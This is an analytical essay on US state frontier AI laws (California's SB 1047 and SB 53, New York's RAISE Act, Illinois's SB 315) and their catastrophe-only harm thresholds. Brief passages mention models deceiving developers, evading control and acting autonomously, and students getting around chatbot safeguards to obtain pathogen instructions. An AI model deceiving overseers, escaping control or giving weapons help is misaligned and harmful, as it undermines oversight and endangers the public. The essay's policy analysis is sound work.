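# Catastrophe-only harm thresholds in frontier AI laws, and the case against them

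## How an AI law decides which harms it covers

Frontier AI laws place duties on the companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose AI models. Three US states have enacted one: California with SB 53 in September 2025, New York with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and Illinois with SB 315 in July 2026. Developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and report serious incidents to the state. All three laws define a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. This definition excludes discrimination and most harm that reaches people one at a time.

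Other AI laws address harms short of catastrophe. Colorado's 2024 statute covered automated decisions about jobs, loans and similar goods. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, protects health, safety and fundamental rights. Every such law has to settle which companies have duties and which harms those duties cover, and it is hard to judge how much the catastrophe-only laws leave out without separating the two.

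### Coverage tests and harm thresholds

A coverage test determines which companies and models a law applies to. A harm threshold sets what kind of harm the companies' duties cover and how large it must be. Legislators can change either one without changing the other.

The coverage test in state frontier AI laws starts with the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which lawmakers treat as a rough stand-in for what the model can do. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Under SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, meaning further training that adapts the model. Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million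 in the previous calendar year.

Under SB 53, frontier developers with higher revenue have heavier duties. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Only large frontier developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework, and the law's penalty clause names only them.

The law firm Latham & Watkins describes the three states' coverage definitions as "materially identical" in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Only a handful of models were above the states' computing threshold in July 2026, according to *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, which cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations.

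Earlier drafts also used the cost of training. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, according to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The first version of the RAISE Act had the same $100 million test, which New York then dropped to match California, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Under a revenue test, a start-up that spends heavily on training but earns little has only the lighter duties, whereas a cost test would subject it to all of them.

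None of these numbers measures harm. A model from a company below the computing threshold could help someone kill thousands of people, and SB 53 would place no duty on its developer. California's legislators acknowledged in the act's findings that smaller companies' models may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may be needed then. Conversely, a model from a very large company could do damage of a kind the law leaves out.

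The harm threshold sets requirements for the size, kind and cause of harm. Size is the number of casualties or the dollar amount of damage. Kind is what counts as damage: death, serious injury and loss of property qualify, but a fall in a company's share value does not. Cause is how the harm comes about. Under SB 53, the harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a mass-casualty weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes the control of its developer or user. An incident must meet the size, kind and cause requirements together. Crowell & Moring and Wharton's *SB 53*, a commentary from the business school's Accountable AI Lab, mistakenly list the casualty figure and the types of conduct as alternatives, which would mean that any autonomous cyberattack qualifies, whatever its size.

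Drafters have set different thresholds. SB 1047 used "mass casualties", without a figure, or $500 million of damage. The RAISE Act as New York's legislature first passed it used 100 serious injuries or $1 billion, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. The amended act adopted California's lower casualty figure of more than 50.

Legislators chose the narrow list of harms in the enacted laws separately from the focus on a few giant developers, as bills in Utah and Illinois show. Utah's HB 286, by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, applied to developers that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and, much like California's law, put the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million. It also required a child protection plan for chatbots with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach. The bill died in the Utah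 Senate after the White House wrote to oppose it, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported. In Illinois, Representative Daniel Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* proposed a similar joint plan for frontier developers and large chatbot providers.

From January 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. This requirement does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the new state office that will administer the act may recommend any update to it, which could include the harm threshold.

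### Three ways to define a harm

The frontier AI laws define harm by its size. A threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage keeps the number of relevant scenarios small and treats all victims alike. It also excludes harms that reach that size only when added up across separate events.

Discrimination laws define harm by the kind of decision in which it occurs. According to ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), Colorado's SB 24-205 applied to AI systems that contribute substantially to consequential decisions about people, for example in education, employment, lending and health care. It required developers to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The law had no casualty threshold, so one applicant wrongly turned down by a system was enough for the harm to be covered. It had no computing-power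 threshold either, so it could cover a modest scoring program that decides who gets a loan. In a law of this type, the coverage test and the definition of harm are nearly the same, because both depend on how the system is used.

For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU's AI Act covers systemic risk, which includes large-scale effects on public health, safety and fundamental rights, with no fixed number of deaths or euros in damage. The law can therefore cover harms that nobody listed in advance. Its scope is probably less certain as a result, since a company and a regulator can disagree in good faith about whether an effect on rights is large enough to count.

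### One model, two harms

Suppose a company with several billion dollars in revenue has trained a model using well over 10^26 operations. One user gets expert-level help from the model in making a biological weapon and releases a pathogen that kills 200 people. A recruitment software company builds on the same model to rank job applicants, and over three years its software screens out 40,000 qualified people because of their age or a disability.

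California's coverage test gives the same result in both cases because the developer and the model are the same, but the cases differ under the harm threshold. The pathogen case meets every condition of the threshold because it involves far more than 50 deaths in one incident and expert-level help with a biological weapon. The developer's main defense would be that the information was publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind.

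The hiring case fails at each step. Nobody has died or suffered an injury in the ordinary sense, and a job someone never got is hard to describe as lost property. The 40,000 rejections are separate events at many employers, and ranking applicants is not listed conduct. The developer would still have to publish the general transparency report, which states a model's intended uses and any restrictions on them, but SB 53 would not require it to look for the bias or report it.

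Unlike a catastrophe-only law, Colorado's 2024 law covers ranking job applicants but not releasing a pathogen, because it applies to consequential decisions, such as those about access to work or credit. The EU AI Act has provisions relevant to both.

### What the definition does inside the statute

Nearly every operative duty in SB 53 uses the phrase "catastrophic risk", so the definition of that phrase limits what the duties cover. The act defines a safety framework as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. A framework can therefore omit discrimination and still comply. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment of models they use internally. The act bans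 misleading public statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with the framework. A misleading statement about bias would be unlawful only under some other law.

Incident reporting is slightly wider. A critical safety incident includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, and certain cases where a model deceives its developer, if they show a materially increased catastrophic risk. But a single death or bodily injury is enough where someone has stolen or tampered with a model's parameters, or where the developer has lost control of the model. Legislators narrowed some of these categories to events that actually result in harm, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

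The same definition limits whistleblower protection. California and Illinois protect employees whose job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they disclose a violation of the act or a substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk. An employee who warns that a hiring tool is biased would have to rely on general whistleblower laws. New York's amended act has no whistleblower section.

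The definition of a covered harm usually does not make anyone liable for that harm. SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek, for four failures: not publishing or sending a required document, making a misleading statement, not reporting an incident, and breaking the company's own framework. New York and Illinois use a similar list with a ceiling of $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois also penalizes failure to obtain an independent audit, according to the Illinois General Assembly's version of the bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. In the pathogen example, a developer that had followed its framework, told the truth and reported on time would owe California nothing under SB 53, even if 200 people died. The families would have to sue under ordinary law, which all three acts leave in place. The New York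 and Illinois acts expressly give private parties no right to sue for violations.

The Wharton commentary describes this design as preventive rather than punitive and offers two explanations. The first is that lawsuits come too late for a catastrophe, so regulators need to act beforehand. The second is that SB 53's drafters made concessions to industry after the veto of SB 1047 so that a bill could survive. The second explanation fits the texts better, since SB 1047 was also preventive and still attached penalties to harm. A violation that caused death, bodily harm or property damage, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, could cost a developer up to 10 percent of the price of the computing used in training, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model at the bill's $100 million threshold, the maximum fines were $10 million and $30 million. The definition of critical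 harm set what developers had to guard against, but the penalty clause had no casualty minimum, so a violation that caused one death was enough for a fine.

### The main laws, 2024 to 2026

The dates of the federal steps below come mainly from Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The dates of Colorado's replacement law and the Federal Trade Commission's proposal come from Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

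- **May 2024:** Colorado enacts SB 24-205, on algorithmic discrimination.
- **August 2024:** The EU AI Act enters into force.
- **August 2024:** California's Assembly passes SB 1047 by 41 votes to 9, as Fortune (2024) reported.
- **September 2024:** Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- **June 2025:** New York's legislature passes the first version of the RAISE Act.
- **1 July 2025:** The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
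- **29 September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as the nation's first frontier AI safety law.
- **11 December 2025:** President Trump signs Executive Order 14365, which directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.
- **December 2025:** Governor Kathy Hochul signs the RAISE Act after the legislature agrees to revise it.
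- **1 January 2026:** SB 53 takes effect.
- **20 March 2026:** The White House publishes a legislative framework for a single national standard.
- **Spring 2026:** Hochul signs the revised RAISE Act, effective 1 January 2027, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes as an alignment with California's law.
- **14 May 2026:** Governor Jared Polis signs a notice-based replacement for Colorado's 2024 law.
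- **1 July 2026:** The Federal Trade Commission seeks comment on a statement that federal law displaces conflicting state laws like Colorado's.
- **6 July 2026:** Governor JB Pritzker signs Illinois's SB 315, whose framework and audit duties begin in 2028.
- **23 July 2026:** Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that would bar new state duties on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.
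- **3 November 2026:** Democrats win majorities in both houses of Congress, a result whose consequences for AI policy were still unclear to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.
- **19 November 2026:** Trahan publishes an outline that would turn the FRONTIER Act's clause into floor preemption, under which more protective state laws survive.
- **1 December 2026:** At a Washington panel that Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, covered, Fiefia proposes that Congress handle catastrophic risks and leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states.

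## California's SB 1047 and Governor Newsom's veto

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Legislators amended the bill ten times before it reached Governor Newsom in September, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

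### What counted as a critical harm

SB 1047 required the developers of "covered models", its name for models above both its computing and cost thresholds, to guard against critical harm. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the enrolled text that went to the governor, listed four kinds:

- The creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties.
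- Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carries out or for which it gives precise instructions.
- Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model that acts with limited human oversight. The conduct had to result in death, great bodily injury or damage to or loss of property, and it had to be something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it.
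- Other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The bill gave no number for "mass casualties", so a developer could not have known whether an attack that killed 20 people would qualify. The weapons category also had no alternative threshold in dollars. If someone had used a model to help contaminate a port with a radiological device, at a cost of $2 billion but without casualties, the Attorney General would have had to rely on the bill's catch-all category.

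In other respects the definition was wider than the one California enacted a year later. It had no single-incident clause, and it expressly counted a series of cyberattacks. The June version of the cyberattack category had allowed for harm "in a single incident or over multiple related incidents", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The $500 million figure applied to "damage" rather than "property damage", so one could argue that lost output during a long power cut would count. The catch-all could cover unlisted dangers, but only those to public safety and security, so it would not have covered a hiring tool that wrongly rejected 40,000 people, however much they lost.

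A covered model, or a copy or modified copy of one, also had to have "caused or materially enabled" the harm. In most of the scenarios that worried the bill's supporters, a person would cause the harm and the model would only help, so most disputes would have depended on whether the model had "materially enabled" it.

Legislators then excluded three kinds of harm. The first was harm from information a covered model provided, if an ordinary person could reasonably have found that information in a source other than a covered model. The second was harm from a covered model combined with other software, if the model had not materially contributed to the software's ability to cause the harm. The third was harm that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model had not caused or materially enabled.

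The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide to the August 2024 version, interprets the exclusion about the developer's own acts strictly. It predicts that judges would often ask whether the developer's act was a but-for cause, meaning that the attacker could not have done the harm without it. The enrolled text contains no such test. Help can be material even if the attacker would have succeeded alone after another year's work, so a court could have held a developer responsible in cases that the guide would rule out.

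### From "hazardous capability" to "critical harm"

In the spring of 2024, the bill depended on what a model could do. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, a model had a "hazardous capability" if someone could use it to enable one of the listed harms and that harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without such a model. The capability counted even if it would appear only after outside experts had modified the model.

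The list of harms was close to the final one. It covered mass-casualty weapons, $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, $500 million of damage through autonomous criminal conduct, and comparably severe threats. The cyberattack and autonomous-crime categories did not yet include mass casualties as an alternative to the dollar figure, so an autonomous model that killed a thousand people without destroying much property would have qualified only as a comparable threat. By June legislators had added mass casualties to both categories and replaced the old term with "critical harm".

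Under the April bill, a developer had to decide before training a model whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. It had to certify the finding under penalty of perjury. A developer that could make the determination avoided most of the bill's safeguards, while one that could not had to adopt a safety protocol, build a way to shut the model down and test the model after training.

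Suppose a model can design a nerve agent, but nobody has broken the filters its developer put around it. Under the April text, the model has a hazardous capability because experts could remove the filters, so the developer must take on the full set of duties. Under the enrolled text, every developer of a covered model has those duties from the start, and this developer must take reasonable care to prevent an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Testing could take the filters into account.

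The standard of proof became easier to meet as the bill was amended. In April, a developer seeking the exemption had to "reasonably exclude" the danger. The June version required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk, and the final version required "reasonable care". The Assembly committee also removed the exemption, by then renamed the limited duty exemption, so more developers had duties but each had a lower standard to meet. That trade was sensible because developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it after training, so no company could honestly swear beforehand that a model would lack a particular ability.

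### What developers would have had to do

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, build the ability to carry out a full shutdown, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to identify a testing procedure, describe the conditions for a shutdown, and state its requirements in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy and give the Attorney General the full one on request.

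A "full shutdown" meant stopping the model's training and the operation of every copy the developer controlled. Critics had feared that the bill would require a kill switch in models that anyone can download. The Assembly committee called that a misconception, since the duty covered only copies the developer controlled. For the same reason, a company could not have recalled a dangerous model after releasing its parameters.

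Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. The developer also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to make the model's actions traceable to the model. The bill prohibited release if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a substantive limit on what companies could sell that none of the later state laws has.

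Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law. To decide whether a developer had met it, courts would have considered the quality of its protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, and how the protocol compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models. If the whole industry had been careless, the comparison would have helped each company's defence. The bill made these factors relevant "but not conclusive", so a court could still have found common practice inadequate.

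From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance each year, and a senior officer would have signed an annual statement to the Attorney General. Developers would have had 72 hours to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident", such as the theft of a model's parameters or a critical failure of controls, but only if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The Attorney General could have sought an injunction for a violation before any harm occurred. The April version of the bill had allowed injunctions, damages and shutdown orders only after harm or in response to an imminent threat.

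The bill's proposed Board of Frontier Models reflected the same narrow definition of harm. The nine-member board would have approved the state's regulations and guidance. The bill reserved one seat each for experts in mass-casualty weapons, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, but none for anyone with knowledge of civil rights or consumer protection.

### How the legislature voted

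The Senate first passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed an amended version on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to the amendments on 29 August.

Published counts of the Assembly vote differ. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) and Fortune both gave 41 to 9. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a press release Senator Scott Wiener's office issued on the day of the vote, gave 49 to 15. Campus Technology's *California Passes AI Safety Legislation, Awaits Governor's Signature* (2024) gave 45 to 15. The bill history on FastDemocracy records 48 to 16, with 15 members not voting.

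The 48 to 16 count is the most reliable because it comes with a page number in the Assembly's journal and the names of all 48 members who voted yes. The other figures were probably earlier tallies, because Assembly members can add or change votes after the roll call if the result stays the same. A bill needs at least 41 votes to pass the 80-seat chamber. One member switching from yes to no would account for the difference between Wiener's figure and the final one.

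The final Senate vote was 30 to 9. Opposition had grown from one senator to nine between May and August, even though most of the amendments had made the bill milder. Overriding a veto requires two-thirds of each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The bill had enough votes in the Senate but was six short in the Assembly, and the legislature never overrode the veto.

### Newsom's reasons

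In his veto message to the Senate (Office of the Governor of California), Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wanted safety protocols and enforceable consequences for bad actors, and he accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did not. Industry opponents, including OpenAI, had strongly resisted the bill (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*), but Newsom based his veto on how the bill chose its targets.

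Newsom first argued that SB 1047 could give the public a "false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous or more so. He also argued that it might hold back innovation that served the public.

Newsom then objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wrote that it would therefore apply stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

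Newsom's remaining objection was that regulation should rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He pointed to the federal AI Safety Institute's work on guidance and to his own agencies' studies of threats to infrastructure, but gave no example of a finding that would have changed the bill. His demand for evidence is also hard to reconcile with his agreement that the state should not wait for a disaster, since there is little direct evidence about an event that has not yet happened.

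A later analysis by the California State Assembly quotes the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on this dilemma. Measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence may make mitigation impossible if capabilities jump suddenly. Wiener favored early action. When the Assembly passed the bill, he praised the Assembly for "working proactively" and argued that innovation and safety could go together.

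### Two objections with different remedies

In his veto message, Newsom conflated two objections that would lead to different laws. One was that a model's size is a poor proxy for its danger, and the other was that the bill ignored context.

If size is a poor proxy for danger, legislators could fix that with a better coverage test and leave the harm threshold as it was. A law could apply to any model that performs well on tests of dangerous skills, whatever it cost to train. It would probably cover more companies than SB 1047 would have, including some start-ups.

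If context is what matters, the remedy is a different kind of law that places duties on people who use AI to make consequential decisions. Colorado had enacted such a law four months earlier, and California's own attempt, AB 2930, failed in the same session as SB 1047. A context-based law would protect a job applicant whom a hiring tool rejects but leave a company free to draft routine emails with a large model.

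A law based on deployment context, though, would do little about the harms SB 1047 covered. Someone who asks a chatbot at home for help with a pathogen is not in a high-risk environment in the usual sense. Nobody is deciding on a job or a loan, and the conversation may contain no sensitive data. The danger comes from what the model can do for whoever is using it, and only the developer can test for that before release. To prevent the catastrophes that Newsom had agreed the state must prevent, he would have needed a law like SB 1047 as well as one based on context.

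Newsom's complaint about basic functions also overstated the bill's reach. According to the section-by-section guide, SB 1047 placed obligations only on developers and the operators of large computing clusters, apart from a ban on retaliation that also applied to contractors. A shop that used a covered model to answer customers' emails would have had no duties. The duties would have fallen on the developer, once for each model, because a model that writes emails might also help with a cyberattack.

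Still, part of the context objection holds. Newsom opened with a list of current risks, including misinformation, deepfakes, loss of privacy and disruption of the workforce, and noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks in the previous 30 days. SB 1047 would have done nothing about most of the risks he listed, and its supporters never claimed it would. Wiener's office said the bill aimed to prevent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, weapons of mass destruction and automated crime.

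### Is model size a poor proxy?

Supporters defended the size limit as a protection for smaller companies. The Assembly committee stressed that the requirements applied only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, and that only new legislation could change this limit. It judged the duties "not onerous" because the required risk assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines and procedures that developers already claimed to follow. The section-by-section guide adds that negligence law already obliges developers to take reasonable care.

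This defence addresses the worry about start-ups but worsens the one about small, dangerous models. The bill's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million imply a price of $1 per 10^18 operations. Once computing is cheaper than that, a model trained with just over 10^26 operations costs less than $100 million and falls outside the bill. At half that price, the effective threshold is 2 × 10^26 operations, and at a tenth it is 10^27. The agency in charge could have lowered the computing threshold from 2027, but it could not have changed the dollar threshold, which would also have risen each year with inflation.

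Training methods also improve, so a developer can reach a given level of ability with fewer operations. Over time, both trends would have moved models of a fixed level of danger out of the law's reach, even though the numbers in the statute hardly changed.

Newsom vetoed the bill for a weakness that its April version had at least partly fixed. That version also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations, as judged by common benchmarks, so a cheap model that matched an expensive one would have had the same duties. The clause was gone by June. Judging by the committee's assurance about the $100 million limit, legislators probably removed it because a small company could not be certain that it was exempt under a benchmark test, since its model might turn out better than expected. Industry would probably have liked the clause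 even less than the final bill.

The bill's definition of a "derivative" could also have excluded some smaller models. The bill made the original developer responsible for copies of its model, including those that others had fine-tuned on a modest budget. A separate small model trained on the large model's answers is not a copy, so the bill would not have covered it unless it passed the thresholds by itself. Developers use this technique, called distillation, to make cheap models that perform much like expensive ones.

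The exclusion for public information had a related flaw. Harm did not count if an ordinary person could have found the information in a source other than a covered model, and a small, free chatbot is such a source. If a chatbot below the threshold could explain how to make a weapon, the developer of a covered model that gave the same explanation could argue that no critical harm had occurred. As small models improved, the developers of large ones would therefore have been responsible for less. SB 53 closed this gap by not counting other general-purpose models as public sources.

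One provision of the enrolled bill did cover risks from models below the thresholds. It protected employees of covered developers, and of their contractors, who warned the state about an unreasonable risk of critical harm from any AI model. But employees of a company that made only small models had no such protection.

In June 2024 the Assembly committee described the covered models as so advanced that they were "not yet known to exist". By 2026 only a handful of models exceeded the computing threshold, although projections that Crowell & Moring cites show that number growing steeply by 2030. Both the small number and the expected growth support part of Newsom's criticism. A threshold that covers a handful of models leaves every other model without any duties, however capable. If the projections hold, a threshold based on computing alone will soon cover too many models to separate the frontier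 from the rest.

Counting large models does not show whether a small one is as dangerous. That depends on how long it takes for a cheap or freely downloadable model to match the first model that can give real help with a weapon or a major cyberattack. If the delay is a year or more, duties on the largest developers give the state and its hospitals, laboratories and network operators at least a year to prepare for each new danger. If it is a few months, the duties give them very little time, and a downloadable model cannot be taken back. Newsom wrote that small models as dangerous as large ones "may emerge", but he named no existing example and did not estimate the delay.

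On balance, Newsom's objection is a good reason to revise a size threshold often and add a capability test, but a weaker reason to have no law. Large developers usually reach new capabilities first because they spend the most on training, and his veto left both large and small models uncovered.

### The same test in SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, one year after the veto. The law kept SB 1047's computing threshold and reserved the heavier duties for developers with high revenue.

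These tests measure danger no better than the ones he had rejected. Revenue is arguably a worse proxy than computing power, since it does not describe the model. A company with $400 million in revenue could train a more dangerous model than a company with $600 million and still have lighter duties. SB 53 still does not cover smaller, specialized models. It also does not take into account high-risk settings, critical decisions or sensitive data, so the context objection applies fully to it.

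Newsom's two positions are easier to reconcile if a size test also identifies which companies can afford to comply, which revenue measures reasonably well. The consequences of covering the wrong companies also depend on what the law requires of them. Under SB 1047, a harmless large model would have needed shutdown capability, annual audits and a judgment that its release posed no unreasonable risk. According to the California State Assembly, SB 53 prescribes no particular standards and requires developers only to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Such a law places little burden on the developer of a harmless model covered by mistake.

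This reasoning addresses only Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 was too strict with large models. It does not address dangerous small models, and a law that leaves them out can create the same false sense of security whether its duties are heavy or light. The yearly review of SB 53's coverage definitions partly provides the adaptability he had asked for. SB 1047 would have gone further by letting an agency change the computing threshold through regulation.

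## California's SB 53 and its definition of catastrophic risk

SB 53, Senator Wiener's successor to SB 1047, began in early 2025 as a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies, and the Senate passed it in that form 37–0. In July he expanded it into a transparency bill for the largest developers, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025). He ended one announcement with the words "No liability" and described the text as a working draft. By September legislators had rewritten much of it, including the definition of catastrophic risk.

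### Which risks need disclosure

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had lobbied against the bill, led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. The group's June 2025 report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), advised legislators to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines.

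The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), in its September analysis of SB 53, used this test to justify the bill's list of conduct, arguing that everything on it used to take expert knowledge. A search engine can point someone to the deadliest pathogens, but a frontier model can guide that person through making a new one. A large cyberattack once took a skilled computer scientist, but a model can now write the malware and find the weak points itself.

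Marginal risk is a good reason for the list but not for limiting the law to catastrophes. A model that ranks job applicants for thousands of employers may also add a danger that older technology did not pose. The committee did not argue why a concern with marginal risk should lead to a focus on mass casualties.

The committee's own survey of the evidence makes the step harder to defend. It counted bias, deepfakes, privacy violations and lost jobs among the risks that had already had real-world effects, and called widespread harm from malicious users or from loss of control "less-established" and more speculative. SB 53 covers some of these more speculative risks but almost none of those that had already had effects.

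The best defense of this choice is that disclosure helps most where outsiders have the least evidence. A researcher can send invented applications to a hiring tool and look for bias, but only the developer can test an unreleased model with its safeguards off. The working group made a similar case for transparency, and compared AI developers with the tobacco companies that hid what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. The comparison supports disclosure in general but fits SB 53 poorly, because smoking kills people one at a time over decades, and a product that did harm in the same way would never meet the act's single-incident clause.

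### The definition clause by clause

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk with three exclusions. The definition begins with a "foreseeable and material risk", but the act defines neither adjective. Suppose a developer estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that its model will help someone start an epidemic that kills a million people. The expected toll is 100 deaths, but the act doesn't specify whether odds that low are material. The developer makes the first judgment, because it chooses the thresholds at which it treats a model's abilities as dangerous.

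The risk must come from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, so the definition covers models before release, including those that company engineers are testing or that thieves might copy from a server.

The developer's activity must also "materially contribute" to the harm. SB 1047 had required a model to have caused or materially enabled it, which is probably a stricter test. If a model cuts the time a chemist needs to make a nerve agent from a year to a month, it clearly contributed to the attack, but whether it enabled the attack is debatable. The looser wording adds little burden for developers because SB 53 does not make them liable for the harm.

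Deaths and serious injuries count together, so an attack that kills 20 people and seriously injures 31 meets the casualty threshold. The act does not define a serious injury. An incident can instead meet the damage threshold by causing more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, tangible or intangible property. Losses in the value of equity do not count. If a cyberattack destroys $300 million of a bank's data and equipment and the bank's market value then falls by $5 billion, only the $300 million counts. It is unclear whether a hospital's lost income during a shutdown is a loss of property.

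The definition then requires the harm to arise from a single incident in which a frontier model engages in listed conduct. This phrase directly follows the words about property, so a reader could take it to apply only to property damage. On that reading, a chatbot whose bad medical advice seriously injured 51 people over several years would pose a catastrophic risk. The committee's analysis rules this out because it lists the casualty and property figures before requiring "such harm" to arise from a single incident involving listed conduct. California courts often consult committee analyses when a statute is ambiguous.

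A harm must therefore be large enough and also arise through listed conduct. The committee's own synopsis obscures this, as the Crowell & Moring and Wharton summaries do, since it reduces catastrophic risks to those that would result in "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage". Two cases show why both conditions matter:

- A hospital chain's AI system gives patients the wrong dose one night, and 60 of them die. The toll is high enough, but a dosing error is not listed conduct.
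- A model acting alone breaks into a company and destroys $40 million of data. An unsupervised cyberattack is listed conduct, but the damage is far too small.

SB 53 covers neither event.

### The listed conduct

One of the three kinds of conduct the act lists is expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The attacker can be a person who uses the model as an adviser. The committee cited a classroom exercise at MIT in which students without special training used chatbots for an hour, got around the safeguards, identified four potential pandemic pathogens and obtained detailed instructions for making them.

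The committee's main example for chemical weapons was a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a drug-design system to select for toxicity instead of against it. The system generated 40,000 candidate agents within six hours. It was a specialized tool, not a general-purpose model, so SB 53 would not have covered it.

The listed conduct also includes a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, when the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Murder requires malice, and SB 53 does not explain how a court should decide whether a model acted with malice. Manslaughter is not on the list, so a model's killing of 60 people through what would be gross negligence in a human would not qualify under this heading. SB 1047 had included grossly negligent crimes.

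The remaining item, evading the control of the developer or user, is the broadest. It does not require the model to commit a crime, and the act does not define "control". An agent that leaves its test environment and accidentally shuts down a water system would qualify if enough people were hurt.

### The exclusions

The definition excludes information that a model outputs if it is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, the act's term for general-purpose models of any size. A model that repeats a textbook's description of anthrax adds nothing to what a library offers, but one that combines fifty papers into a working procedure and corrects the user's mistakes adds a great deal, even though every fact in the procedure may be public. Most disputes would probably be about whether assembling the facts changes their form. Under the working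 group's test it should, because the assembly used to require an expert.

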